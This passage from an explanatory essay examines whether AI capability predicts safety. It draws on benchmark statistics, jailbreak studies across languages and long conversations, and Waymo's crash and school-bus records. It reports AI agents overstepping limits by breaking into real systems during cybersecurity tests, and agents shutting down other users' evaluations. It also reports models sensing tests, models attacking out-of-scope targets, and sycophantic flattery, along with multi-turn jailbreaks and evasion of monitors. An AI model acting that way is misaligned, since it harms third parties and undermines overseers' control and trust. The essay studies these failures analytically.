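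The R-Judge results show how much depends on the scoring rule. Its official score, called F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge across 20 models, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised had one of only 0.16. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the unsafe records the model catches, and how many of its "unsafe" verdicts are right. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches them all, and its verdicts are right as often as records are unsafe, which is 52.7 percent of the time. It therefore scores

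$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} \approx 0.69$$

That beat five of the 21 models with usable answers, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues did find two tests that agreed, both of which measure compliance with harmful requests. After allowing for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with refusals of harmful requests under jailbreaks, although resampling by developer gave a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm scores correlated only weakly (0.13) with whether a model would blackmail someone or leak secrets in a fictional scenario. A safety score seems to predict behaviour that closely resembles what it tested, so developers should choose tests that resemble the behaviour they want to predict.

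### Small samples, shared developers and saturated tests

One result in the audit shows how easily these surveys mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off, in which models that judged harmless records well were worse at avoiding harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 with those seven models but 0.02 with 18.

Statistics gives a simple guide to how much to trust such numbers. If two orderings of $n$ models are unrelated, their rank correlation still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

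$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For seven models the standard deviation is 0.41, so a correlation of −0.64 is unremarkable. When the researchers drew seven models at random from their 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The next table applies the same guide to the surveys above, taking two standard deviations as the range that chance alone would usually produce. Positive correlations mean more capable models did better.

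| Survey | What capability is compared with | Models | Correlation | Chance range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Robustness to faulty inputs, professional tasks | 10 | 0.30 | ±0.67 |
| Xu and colleagues | Robustness to faulty inputs, tool tasks | 10 | 0.36 | ±0.67 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Avoiding a forbidden tool under pressure | 12 | 0.10 (sign unclear) | ±0.60 |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | 18 | 0.12 | ±0.49 |
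| Wang and colleagues | Ignoring planted instructions (InjecAgent) | 18 | 0.29 | ±0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues | Not blackmailing or leaking | 21 | −0.44 | ±0.45 |
| Wang and colleagues | Not blackmailing or leaking, more models | 40 | −0.16 | ±0.32 |
| Wang and colleagues | Refusing under jailbreaks | 21 | 0.08 | ±0.45 |
| Wang and colleagues | Refusing under jailbreaks, more models | 41 | 0.34 | ±0.32 |

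(The figures for Xu and colleagues, AgentHarm and InjecAgent come from the models' published scores. The one for Sehwag and colleagues is an ordinary correlation, for which the guide is about the same.)

Only the last row falls outside its range, and only slightly. Most of the correlations are positive, as one would expect if capability helped a little on average. The exception is troubling because it concerns blackmail and leaks, which people worry about in capable agents, but that correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when newer models were added. None of these surveys is large enough to rule out a moderate relation in either direction.

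Even the number of models surveyed overstates the evidence, because models from one developer share training data and safety methods. In *PropensityBench*, the three Gemini models used the harmful tool in 68 to 79 percent of scenarios, and the four OpenAI models in 10 to 46 percent. Wang and colleagues controlled for capability among the 41 models in the audit's larger group and found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half in resisting jailbreaks. Among models from the same developer, capability had an average correlation of −0.14 with avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 with resisting jailbreaks. If the developers with the most capable models also spend the most on safety training, a survey will show capable models behaving better even if scale does not improve behaviour. These results do not prove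 that safety training is the cause, because the developers differ in many other ways too.

The last difficulty is that a test can be too easy or too hard to distinguish between models. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request and tied for first place. Averaging over three jailbreaks broke the ties, and the correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72. When the competition's organisers replayed successful attacks against 19 models, most of the models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries, by which point the test no longer separated strong models from weak ones. The shopping benchmark with 2,112 products is also too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, scored zero on the steered version, so the benchmark can't be used to measure whether new models are getting closer to coping with a shop of that size.

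## Differences within one model: harm type, language, user and length of conversation

Testing one model under different conditions avoids the differences between developers that complicate surveys of many models. The best case for the reassuring argument supposes that good behaviour comes from one general competence. If it did, a model should be roughly as hard to misuse on one subject as on another, in Swahili as in English, and after fifty messages as at the start of a conversation.

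### Types of harm

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of new models by looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which work on a range of harmful requests. It records how long an expert needs to find one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests for biological misuse, the expert broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

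In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, the institute's Xander Davies (2025) described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, the same as the older system had taken for biological misuse. Safeguards were uneven even within one category, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough" metric, since it depends on the tester's skill and on luck. A successful jailbreak also doesn't prove that the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them. But a thirtyfold gap within one model is hard to attribute to luck, even if the exact multiple means little.

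Davies and his colleagues attribute the gap to targeted investment. A developer first trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It may then add separate classifiers, which are models that monitor the conversation and flag one kind of content, and pay people to find jailbreaks so that it can fix them. These measures protect the subjects the developer chose. A classifier trained to spot biological misuse, for example, does not detect fraud. Some subjects are also easier to protect because they have few harmless uses, so a strict filter turns away few honest users.

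In the UK AI Security Institute's public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness between models, which gives little support to the hope that smarter models would see through tricks. The institute also describes how capability can make things worse. If the main model understands an obscure language or code that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't, an attacker can use it to get past the monitor.

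Investment and scale seem to work together. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger models learned more from safety training, so the same effort may give more protection as models grow. But the developer still decides which harms to train against, and newer results suggest that some remain neglected. Researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, singled out hate speech and specialised advice as kinds of content with high attack success rates across 15 commercial models, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

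### Languages

For several years, the standard view was that safeguards are weakest in *low-resource languages*, which have little text available for training. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into these languages could jailbreak GPT-4. In 2024, Yue Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in 10 languages.

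In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used MultiJail to find out why models fail. They tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, each pairing one model with one setting for how random its answers are. Each configuration answered each prompt 10 times in each language. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million or so responses, and its verdicts matched those of human graders on more than 93 percent of a sample.

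A raw failure rate doesn't reveal whether a model is weak, a prompt is hard, or a language causes trouble. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to tell a student's ability from a question's difficulty. They modelled the probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

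where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- $\theta_j$, how safe the model is in general;
- $\delta_{jL}$, how much safer or less safe this model is in language $L$ than in English;
- $\beta_i$, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English;
- $\gamma_L$, how much harder language $L$ makes every prompt, for every model;
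- $\tau_{iL}$, how much harder this one prompt is in language $L$ than everything else would predict;
- $\alpha_i$, how sharply the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones.

For English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero. Suppose a model has $\theta = 2$ and a prompt has $\beta = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$. In English the model responds safely with probability $\sigma(3)$, or 95 percent. If Javanese adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the probability falls to 92 percent. If this prompt also has $\tau = 1.5$ in Javanese, the probability falls to 73 percent. A tester who looked only at the Javanese average could easily miss that prompt.

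One shared factor explains most of the differences in which models refuse which prompts, and this is the finding most favourable to transfer. The factor accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the next one. Models that refuse requests about one kind of harm generally refuse the others too, which fits earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal. On XSafety, a second set of prompts, the ratio was 3.3, which the researchers call borderline because their threshold was 3.

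This is consistent with the thirtyfold gap for biological misuse. A shared factor means models that are safer on one subject tend to be safer on others, but any one model can still be much weaker on some subjects. The MultiJail prompts were also plain requests, whereas the institute's experts worked for hours to get past extra classifiers built for one subject. The factor measures a general tendency to refuse rather than capability, so finding it doesn't show that scale increases that tendency.

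There is also some evidence that safety results in some languages help predict results in others. When Zhang and colleagues hid all the results for one language and predicted them from the rest, the predictions ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions depended mostly on how safe the model was elsewhere and how hard the prompt was. For a model family missing from the statistical model's data, however, a simple table of past results for each prompt in each language did slightly better.

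Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, so the older view that models are weakest in low-resource languages did not hold for every model. GPT models were often at their worst in Swahili or Javanese, but across the Grok configurations the failure rate was 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali.

A model might look safe in Bengali only because it misunderstood the request. The researchers checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2 percent of cases, too few to explain the difference. But the 22 configurations that did worst in English represent only a handful of distinct models. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but eight fewer were Grok and eight were now GPT. The reversal, whose cause is not yet known, therefore appears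 on more than one benchmark, though the choice of prompts affects which models show it.

Some pairs of language and concept stayed weak. Even after allowing for the general effect of the language, 44 percent of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34 percent were harder in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages. The hardest pairs more often involved physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than abstract ones, such as discrimination. Bad translation caused a few extreme cases, including a prompt about hot-wiring a car that became one about warming it, but translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the overall variation in $\tau$. Among 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, native speakers judged that 12 referred to something foreign to the culture or lost their threatening tone in the other language.

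Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next. Someone who asks in Javanese and gets a refusal may therefore be more likely to get a harmful answer on a second try, which a test that asks each question once could miss.

Other studies also find no consistent ranking of languages by safety. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), English was the safest language for open-source models and one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet. In a result that favours scale, the study also found that the more accurate a model was in a language, the less often it gave unsafe answers in that language (rank correlation −0.70). Part of that correlation could reflect weak models that do badly at everything, but it makes it plausible that better training in a language also improves safety in it. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tested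 agents over several turns in languages including Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, found that switching from English did not consistently make misuse easier.

A model could refuse every harmful request in a language and still make dangerous translation errors in it. Digital Trends, relaying a report by Rest of World, describes machine translation to or from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

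### Users in crisis

A model's safety also depends on who is using it. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis and reported test scores from before and after an update to GPT-5. The table combines these figures. Its last two columns give the percentage of responses that met OpenAI's standard in deliberately difficult conversations.

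| Situation | Share of weekly users | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27 | 92 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77 | 91 |
| Possible heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50 | 97 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, these shares come to roughly 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. Some people fall into more than one group.

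At most 0.09 percent of messages showed signs of any of the three problems. A chatbot that failed on all of these messages but made no other mistakes would still have an overall failure rate below one in a thousand.

The rarity also makes the shares uncertain. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users are planning suicide, and a detector finds them all but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It flags about 250 people in total. If it wrongly flags two in every thousand, the total rises to about 350 for the same users. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

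The update raised all three scores between two versions of GPT-5, so a new generation of model doesn't explain the gains. OpenAI credits work with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers and rated responses. This supports the view that targeted work fixes weak spots, and the gains came within months. The two areas with the lowest starting scores were not yet part of OpenAI's standard safety tests, while suicide and self-harm had long been included. The three tests may differ in difficulty, so this pattern is only suggestive.

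OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model towards it and scored the model against it, which makes large gains easier to get. Ratings by clinicians are a better check. The clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from the newer model than from GPT-4o, although pairs of clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI also estimates that bad responses in real use fell by 65 to 80 percent, but it doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't calculate how many people in crisis still got one.

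### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Length would matter even if they didn't. If each reply has a chance $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others, a conversation with $n$ replies contains at least one harmful reply with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each reply independently has a 1 percent chance $p$ of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 5 percent in a conversation of 5 replies and 39 percent in one of 50. If safeguards also weaken as the conversation goes on, $p$ rises with each reply and the overall chance grows faster.

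OpenAI responded partly by changing which model answers. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The next month it reported that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. How reassuring this is depends on whether the figure counts whole conversations or single replies. If 95 percent of conversations go well, one in 20 goes wrong, but if the figure is for replies and failures are independent, a conversation of 20 replies has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one bad reply.

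Attackers deliberately spread their attempts over several turns. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack defended models this way. The attacks succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defences with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated, single-prompt attacks. The two kinds of attack differed in both length and attacker, and human attackers may be better than automated ones regardless of length.

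The Cisco researchers compared single prompts with conversations on 15 newer models, using about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in total. The table gives attack success rates in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
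| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |

GPT-5.4 almost never gives in according to the first column, but a buyer who saw only that column would be misled. Settings also matter, since turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the rate at which it gave in during conversations from 88.3 to 43.5 percent. With only about 97 conversations per model, some figures could be off by as much as 10 points, but most gaps in the table are larger than that.

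The table doesn't isolate the effect of length, however. Amazon's Nova Micro and two other Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts. An attacker with several turns can do anything an attacker with one turn can, so extra turns alone can't make the task harder, and the two sets of attacks must differ in other ways. A test made up only of conversations would have missed Nova Micro's greater weakness to single prompts. SC Media reports that Cisco advises publishing both kinds of result and reviewing any model whose rates differ by more than 15 points, which was true of eight of the 15 models.

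### What one prompt can't test

Developers now make similar criticisms of their own tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests that someone built. Anthropic objects to single-prompt tests mainly because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that gives a good first answer may still give a bad one by the fifth turn.

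One of its examples, described by Business Standard, is a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question is harmless by itself, but together they reveal someone preparing a romance scam. To test for this, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and react to the tested model's replies, so each conversation can go differently. If the tested model gives one inappropriate reply, it fails the whole conversation.

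This rule suits the problem, because a scammer needs the information only once. But as the formula above implies, it makes long conversations look worse than short ones even when each reply is equally safe, so two tests are comparable only if their conversations are about the same length. Simulated users may also be unrealistic, because the model playing them may not write the way a frightened or manipulative person does.

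Anthropic also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly, but Anthropic says that for a person in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). The company recommends measuring refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones.

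Zhang and colleagues found that 45 of the 315 prompts in the multilingual benchmark MultiJail were harmless or mostly so, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. A model that refused to answer that question counted as safe. Some of the apparent safety in a language may be unhelpfulness, which matters most to people who have no other source of advice in that language.

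Fixed tests can still be useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better on one of the company's tests also tended to behave better in real use. Some models respected warnings more often in real use than in the test, so the scores were useful for ranking models but did not accurately predict how often those models would misbehave. OpenAI says it is still working to cover longer interactions.

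Most of the tests also vary only one condition at a time. The 1.9 million multilingual responses were answers to single prompts, and OpenAI didn't break down its crisis figures by language. When a Swahili speaker becomes suicidal forty messages into a conversation, conditions that these studies examined separately occur together, and good results on each would not show how the model behaves under the combination.

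## The record of deployed systems

Real use brings all of these conditions together, and people can get hurt when a system fails. But nobody controls the comparison. Failures mostly come to light through incident reports, which omit how often the same system handled the same situation without trouble. Driverless cars are a partial exception, because one company publishes how far its cars have driven.

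### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table shows crashes that injured anyone, per million miles.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (%) |
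|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 |

Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 percent rarer for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers. The gain appears in every city, as the reassuring argument predicts. It also appears in every type of injury crash that Waymo lists, though its size varies widely.

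| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48 |

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. Waymo still has fewer of them than human drivers would, but the reduction is smaller than for other injury crashes.

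Waymo chose the benchmark, which corrects for unreported crashes, but its advantage is too large to come from that correction alone. An estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82 percent rarer, and that comparison uses no such correction.

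*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, found a smaller reduction in crashes. The institute counted crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers overall, but only 35 percent below in San Francisco and 4 percent above in Austin. The Austin figure rests on a small sample, since Waymo had only just started there.

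The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Both show that Waymo crashes less, and IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes overall. But the size of the advantage in one city depends on the method.

Waymo's published rates cover surface streets but not freeways, in cities with little or no snow. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The figures also pool every software release, so they can't show how much larger models or more training data contributed, or how safe the current release is.

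### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a software release dated 20 August introduced the fault. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on.

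All 3,067 cars with the software had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents had happened after the company finished installing it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), which quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus.

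In a later case, the mistake came instead from a remote human assistant in Michigan, so a better driving model might not have helped. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then queried the assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, adds that six vehicles passed the bus, so five had human drivers.

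That case also makes it hard to tell whether Waymo handles school buses worse than people do. Education Week (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a local television station that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. If "thousands" means 2,000, the cars would have had about 32,000 encounters between late September and mid-January. Austin's schools had counted 24 violations by then and Atlanta's six, or about one per 1,000 encounters. The true rate could be much higher, because an encounter may include buses that were simply driving along, and nobody has counted violations in districts without cameras. The statement also included no human rate for comparison.

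In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, compared Waymo's school bus violations in Austin with those of human drivers. He divided Waymo's 24 violations by its local fleet of about 200 cars, which gives 12 percent. He estimated about 1 percent for human drivers, from more than 7,000 violations among some 700,000 residents. This overstates the difference, because a taxi that works all day meets many more school buses than a private car does.

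Koopman's stronger point is that the violations were repeated. Austin's school police said that about 98 percent of the people cited in one semester were not cited again. Waymo's cars share their software, so the fleet is more like one driver caught 24 times. Koopman also argues that most of the company's long record comes from other versions of the software, so it is weak evidence about the current one. The recall supports this argument, since the fault appeared with a single release.

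He proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and should stay out of situations where it isn't. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at school bus times, and Waymo declined, though it has accepted similar limits elsewhere. According to NHTSA's notices, the company tightened its weather restrictions after another recall, over cars that could drive into standing water, and restricted freeway driving after one over closed construction zones. It imposed both limits while it worked on permanent fixes.

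Waymo's good crash record and its school bus failures can both be true, because no car hit anyone while passing a bus and each violation was therefore recorded as an uneventful trip. Even if a car had injured a child, Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes would have risen only from 7 to 8, against the 93 expected from human drivers, and the reduction would have fallen from 92.5 to 91.4 percent.

Crash rates matter most to someone deciding whether a city should allow driverless taxis at all, and according to the published figures, the taxis prevent many injuries. A school district needs to know what the cars do at a stopped school bus, and the update made that behavior worse even though the overall record stayed good. Keeping the cars away from school buses for a few hours a day would have addressed this problem while preserving most of the benefit.

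### The mountain guide

In April 2026, Anthropic had to judge how far an earlier record carries over to a new system when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as its developers intended. It also put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

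The risk being assessed is that a model with access to an organisation's systems uses that access, without being told to, in ways that make serious harm more likely later. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research. The assessment excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

In its system card, the document that describes a model's tests at release, Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the explanation, in which Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs.

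Suppose a novice guide loses one client in 10,000 on an easy hill. An experienced guide would lose one in 50,000 there, but clients hire her for a route where she loses one in 1,000. Her clients face ten times the danger the novice's do, although she is five times safer on the same hill. Similarly, hospitals with the best surgeons can have high death rates because they get the sickest patients.

This argument about exposure fits how Anthropic used the model. Mythos Preview worked more autonomously than any earlier model, on coding and other tasks throughout the company, sometimes with little human involvement. Replacing an older model with it on the same job might lower the risk, but giving it harder jobs with less supervision raises the risk. If exposure were the only reason for the added risk, people could bring it back down by limiting what the model is allowed to do. Anthropic did this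 in part, by offering the model only to a small group of outside customers.

The comparison with a guide is incomplete because a model's skill can make a harmful act more likely to succeed, whereas a guide's skill never makes a fall more likely on a given route. Anthropic notes that the model's ability in software and cybersecurity makes it better at getting around restrictions. The company assesses risk by combining the chance that a model attempts something harmful with the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a new model makes half as many attempts but succeeds three times as often, the risk on the same work rises by half. Climbers also choose their route and bear the danger themselves, but a company's customers may have had no say in what its AI agents are allowed to do.

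The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes an incident that did real but modest damage. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. It shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. A model without access to other users' evaluations could not have done this, however careless.

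None of this establishes that the total risk rose. Establishing that would require knowing the rate of harmful attempts per task, the number of tasks, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage they do, for both the old model and the new one. The developer's judgement that the risk is "higher than for previous models" is plausible, but nobody else can recompute it.

Anthropic's earlier models had run for months without signs of hidden, consistent bad aims, which is some evidence that the same development process will produce more models like them. Anthropic gave this evidence less weight than before because the jump in ability from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than earlier jumps. Koopman raised the same objection about Waymo's miles.

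Later models have not surpassed the best earlier alignment results. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and had a profile similar to Mythos Preview's, but also found some worrying signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported results about the same as Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, though it had the best score yet on an outside test of resistance to planted instructions.

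A small dip on imperfect tests isn't much evidence of decline, but it weakens any forecast that alignment will improve faster than exposure grows. If alignment scores level off while people give models more to do, the guide comparison implies that total risk will rise.

### AI agents out of bounds

The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened in a narrow range of settings. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

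Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. One of the models was Mythos 5, which had just scored well on the company's alignment assessment.

In each case the models were doing work that involves breaking into systems, and they could reach real ones. The UK AI Security Institute's figures suggest that failures also cluster in a small share of runs. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, all of them in just 10 runs. If the actions had been spread at random, they would have fallen in about 18 runs. Something about those 10 runs may have made unsanctioned actions more likely, or one such action may have made the next more likely. Either way, the average of about one action for every six runs is a poor description of individual runs, since 112 had none and the other 10 had nearly two each.

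That count is useful because it includes the uneventful runs. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases have no such count, so we can't tell from them how often such agents break out, or whether newer models do so more often than older ones. The failures themselves are also hard to count. The 700 agents were in contact with one another, so treating them as 700 separate failures would be as misleading as treating one fault shared by 3,067 cars as 3,067 separate faults.

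Some of the clustering may also be because developers record and study cybersecurity tests closely, while an agent that oversteps when tidying a small firm's files may go unnoticed. So the record supports the claim that cybersecurity tests are a dangerous setting, but it can't show that ordinary office work is safe.

Controlled tests can compare models directly. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulation, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent.

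The newer and more capable model did much worse here, but the figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both how often a model tries to attack and how skilled it is at finishing. Astra may have tried no more often than Sol but succeeded more often when it did, though the distinction matters little to whoever owns the targets. The institute also ran the test with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off, so the figures don't apply to ordinary customers, whose version refuses advanced requests of this kind. They are more relevant to anyone who gives such a model wide access and few restrictions.

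Later that month Reuters, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. It may have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the summer's incidents. Either way, OpenAI held back a newer model because of one particular behaviour, and could do so only because it had tested for it.

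### The update that users liked

An average can also suggest that a model has improved when it has become worse, as happened in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

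According to the account OpenAI published in early May, the update did well on standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the test and trial results were good.

Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had weakened another signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Many people enjoy agreement, so a flattering answer can earn a good rating even when it does harm. Waymo's crash rates did not reveal the school bus problem because no collision had happened yet, whereas OpenAI's trial counted the harmful behaviour as an improvement. This is an example of the gap that Diaz and Madaio describe between what a metric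 measures and what people need.

The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI said one of its main lessons was that many people now used it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery about a business plan is a nuisance, but a delusional person may act on flattery that supports the delusion.

The public evidence consisted mostly of screenshots, which people share because they are striking. They can't show how many of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week got dangerous encouragement, or how many acted on it. The episode also isn't direct evidence about scale, because OpenAI had changed the training of an existing model. Afterwards the company committed to blocking a launch over concerns about behaviour even when user trials looked good.

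## How much testing a claim about one deployment needs

A test for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but only if it had been large enough to catch the problem. How large a test must be to support a safety claim depends on how rare the failure is and how many domains the claim covers.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it in one domain, independently of the other times. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any $p$ that would have made such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The largest $p$ left standing solves

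$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

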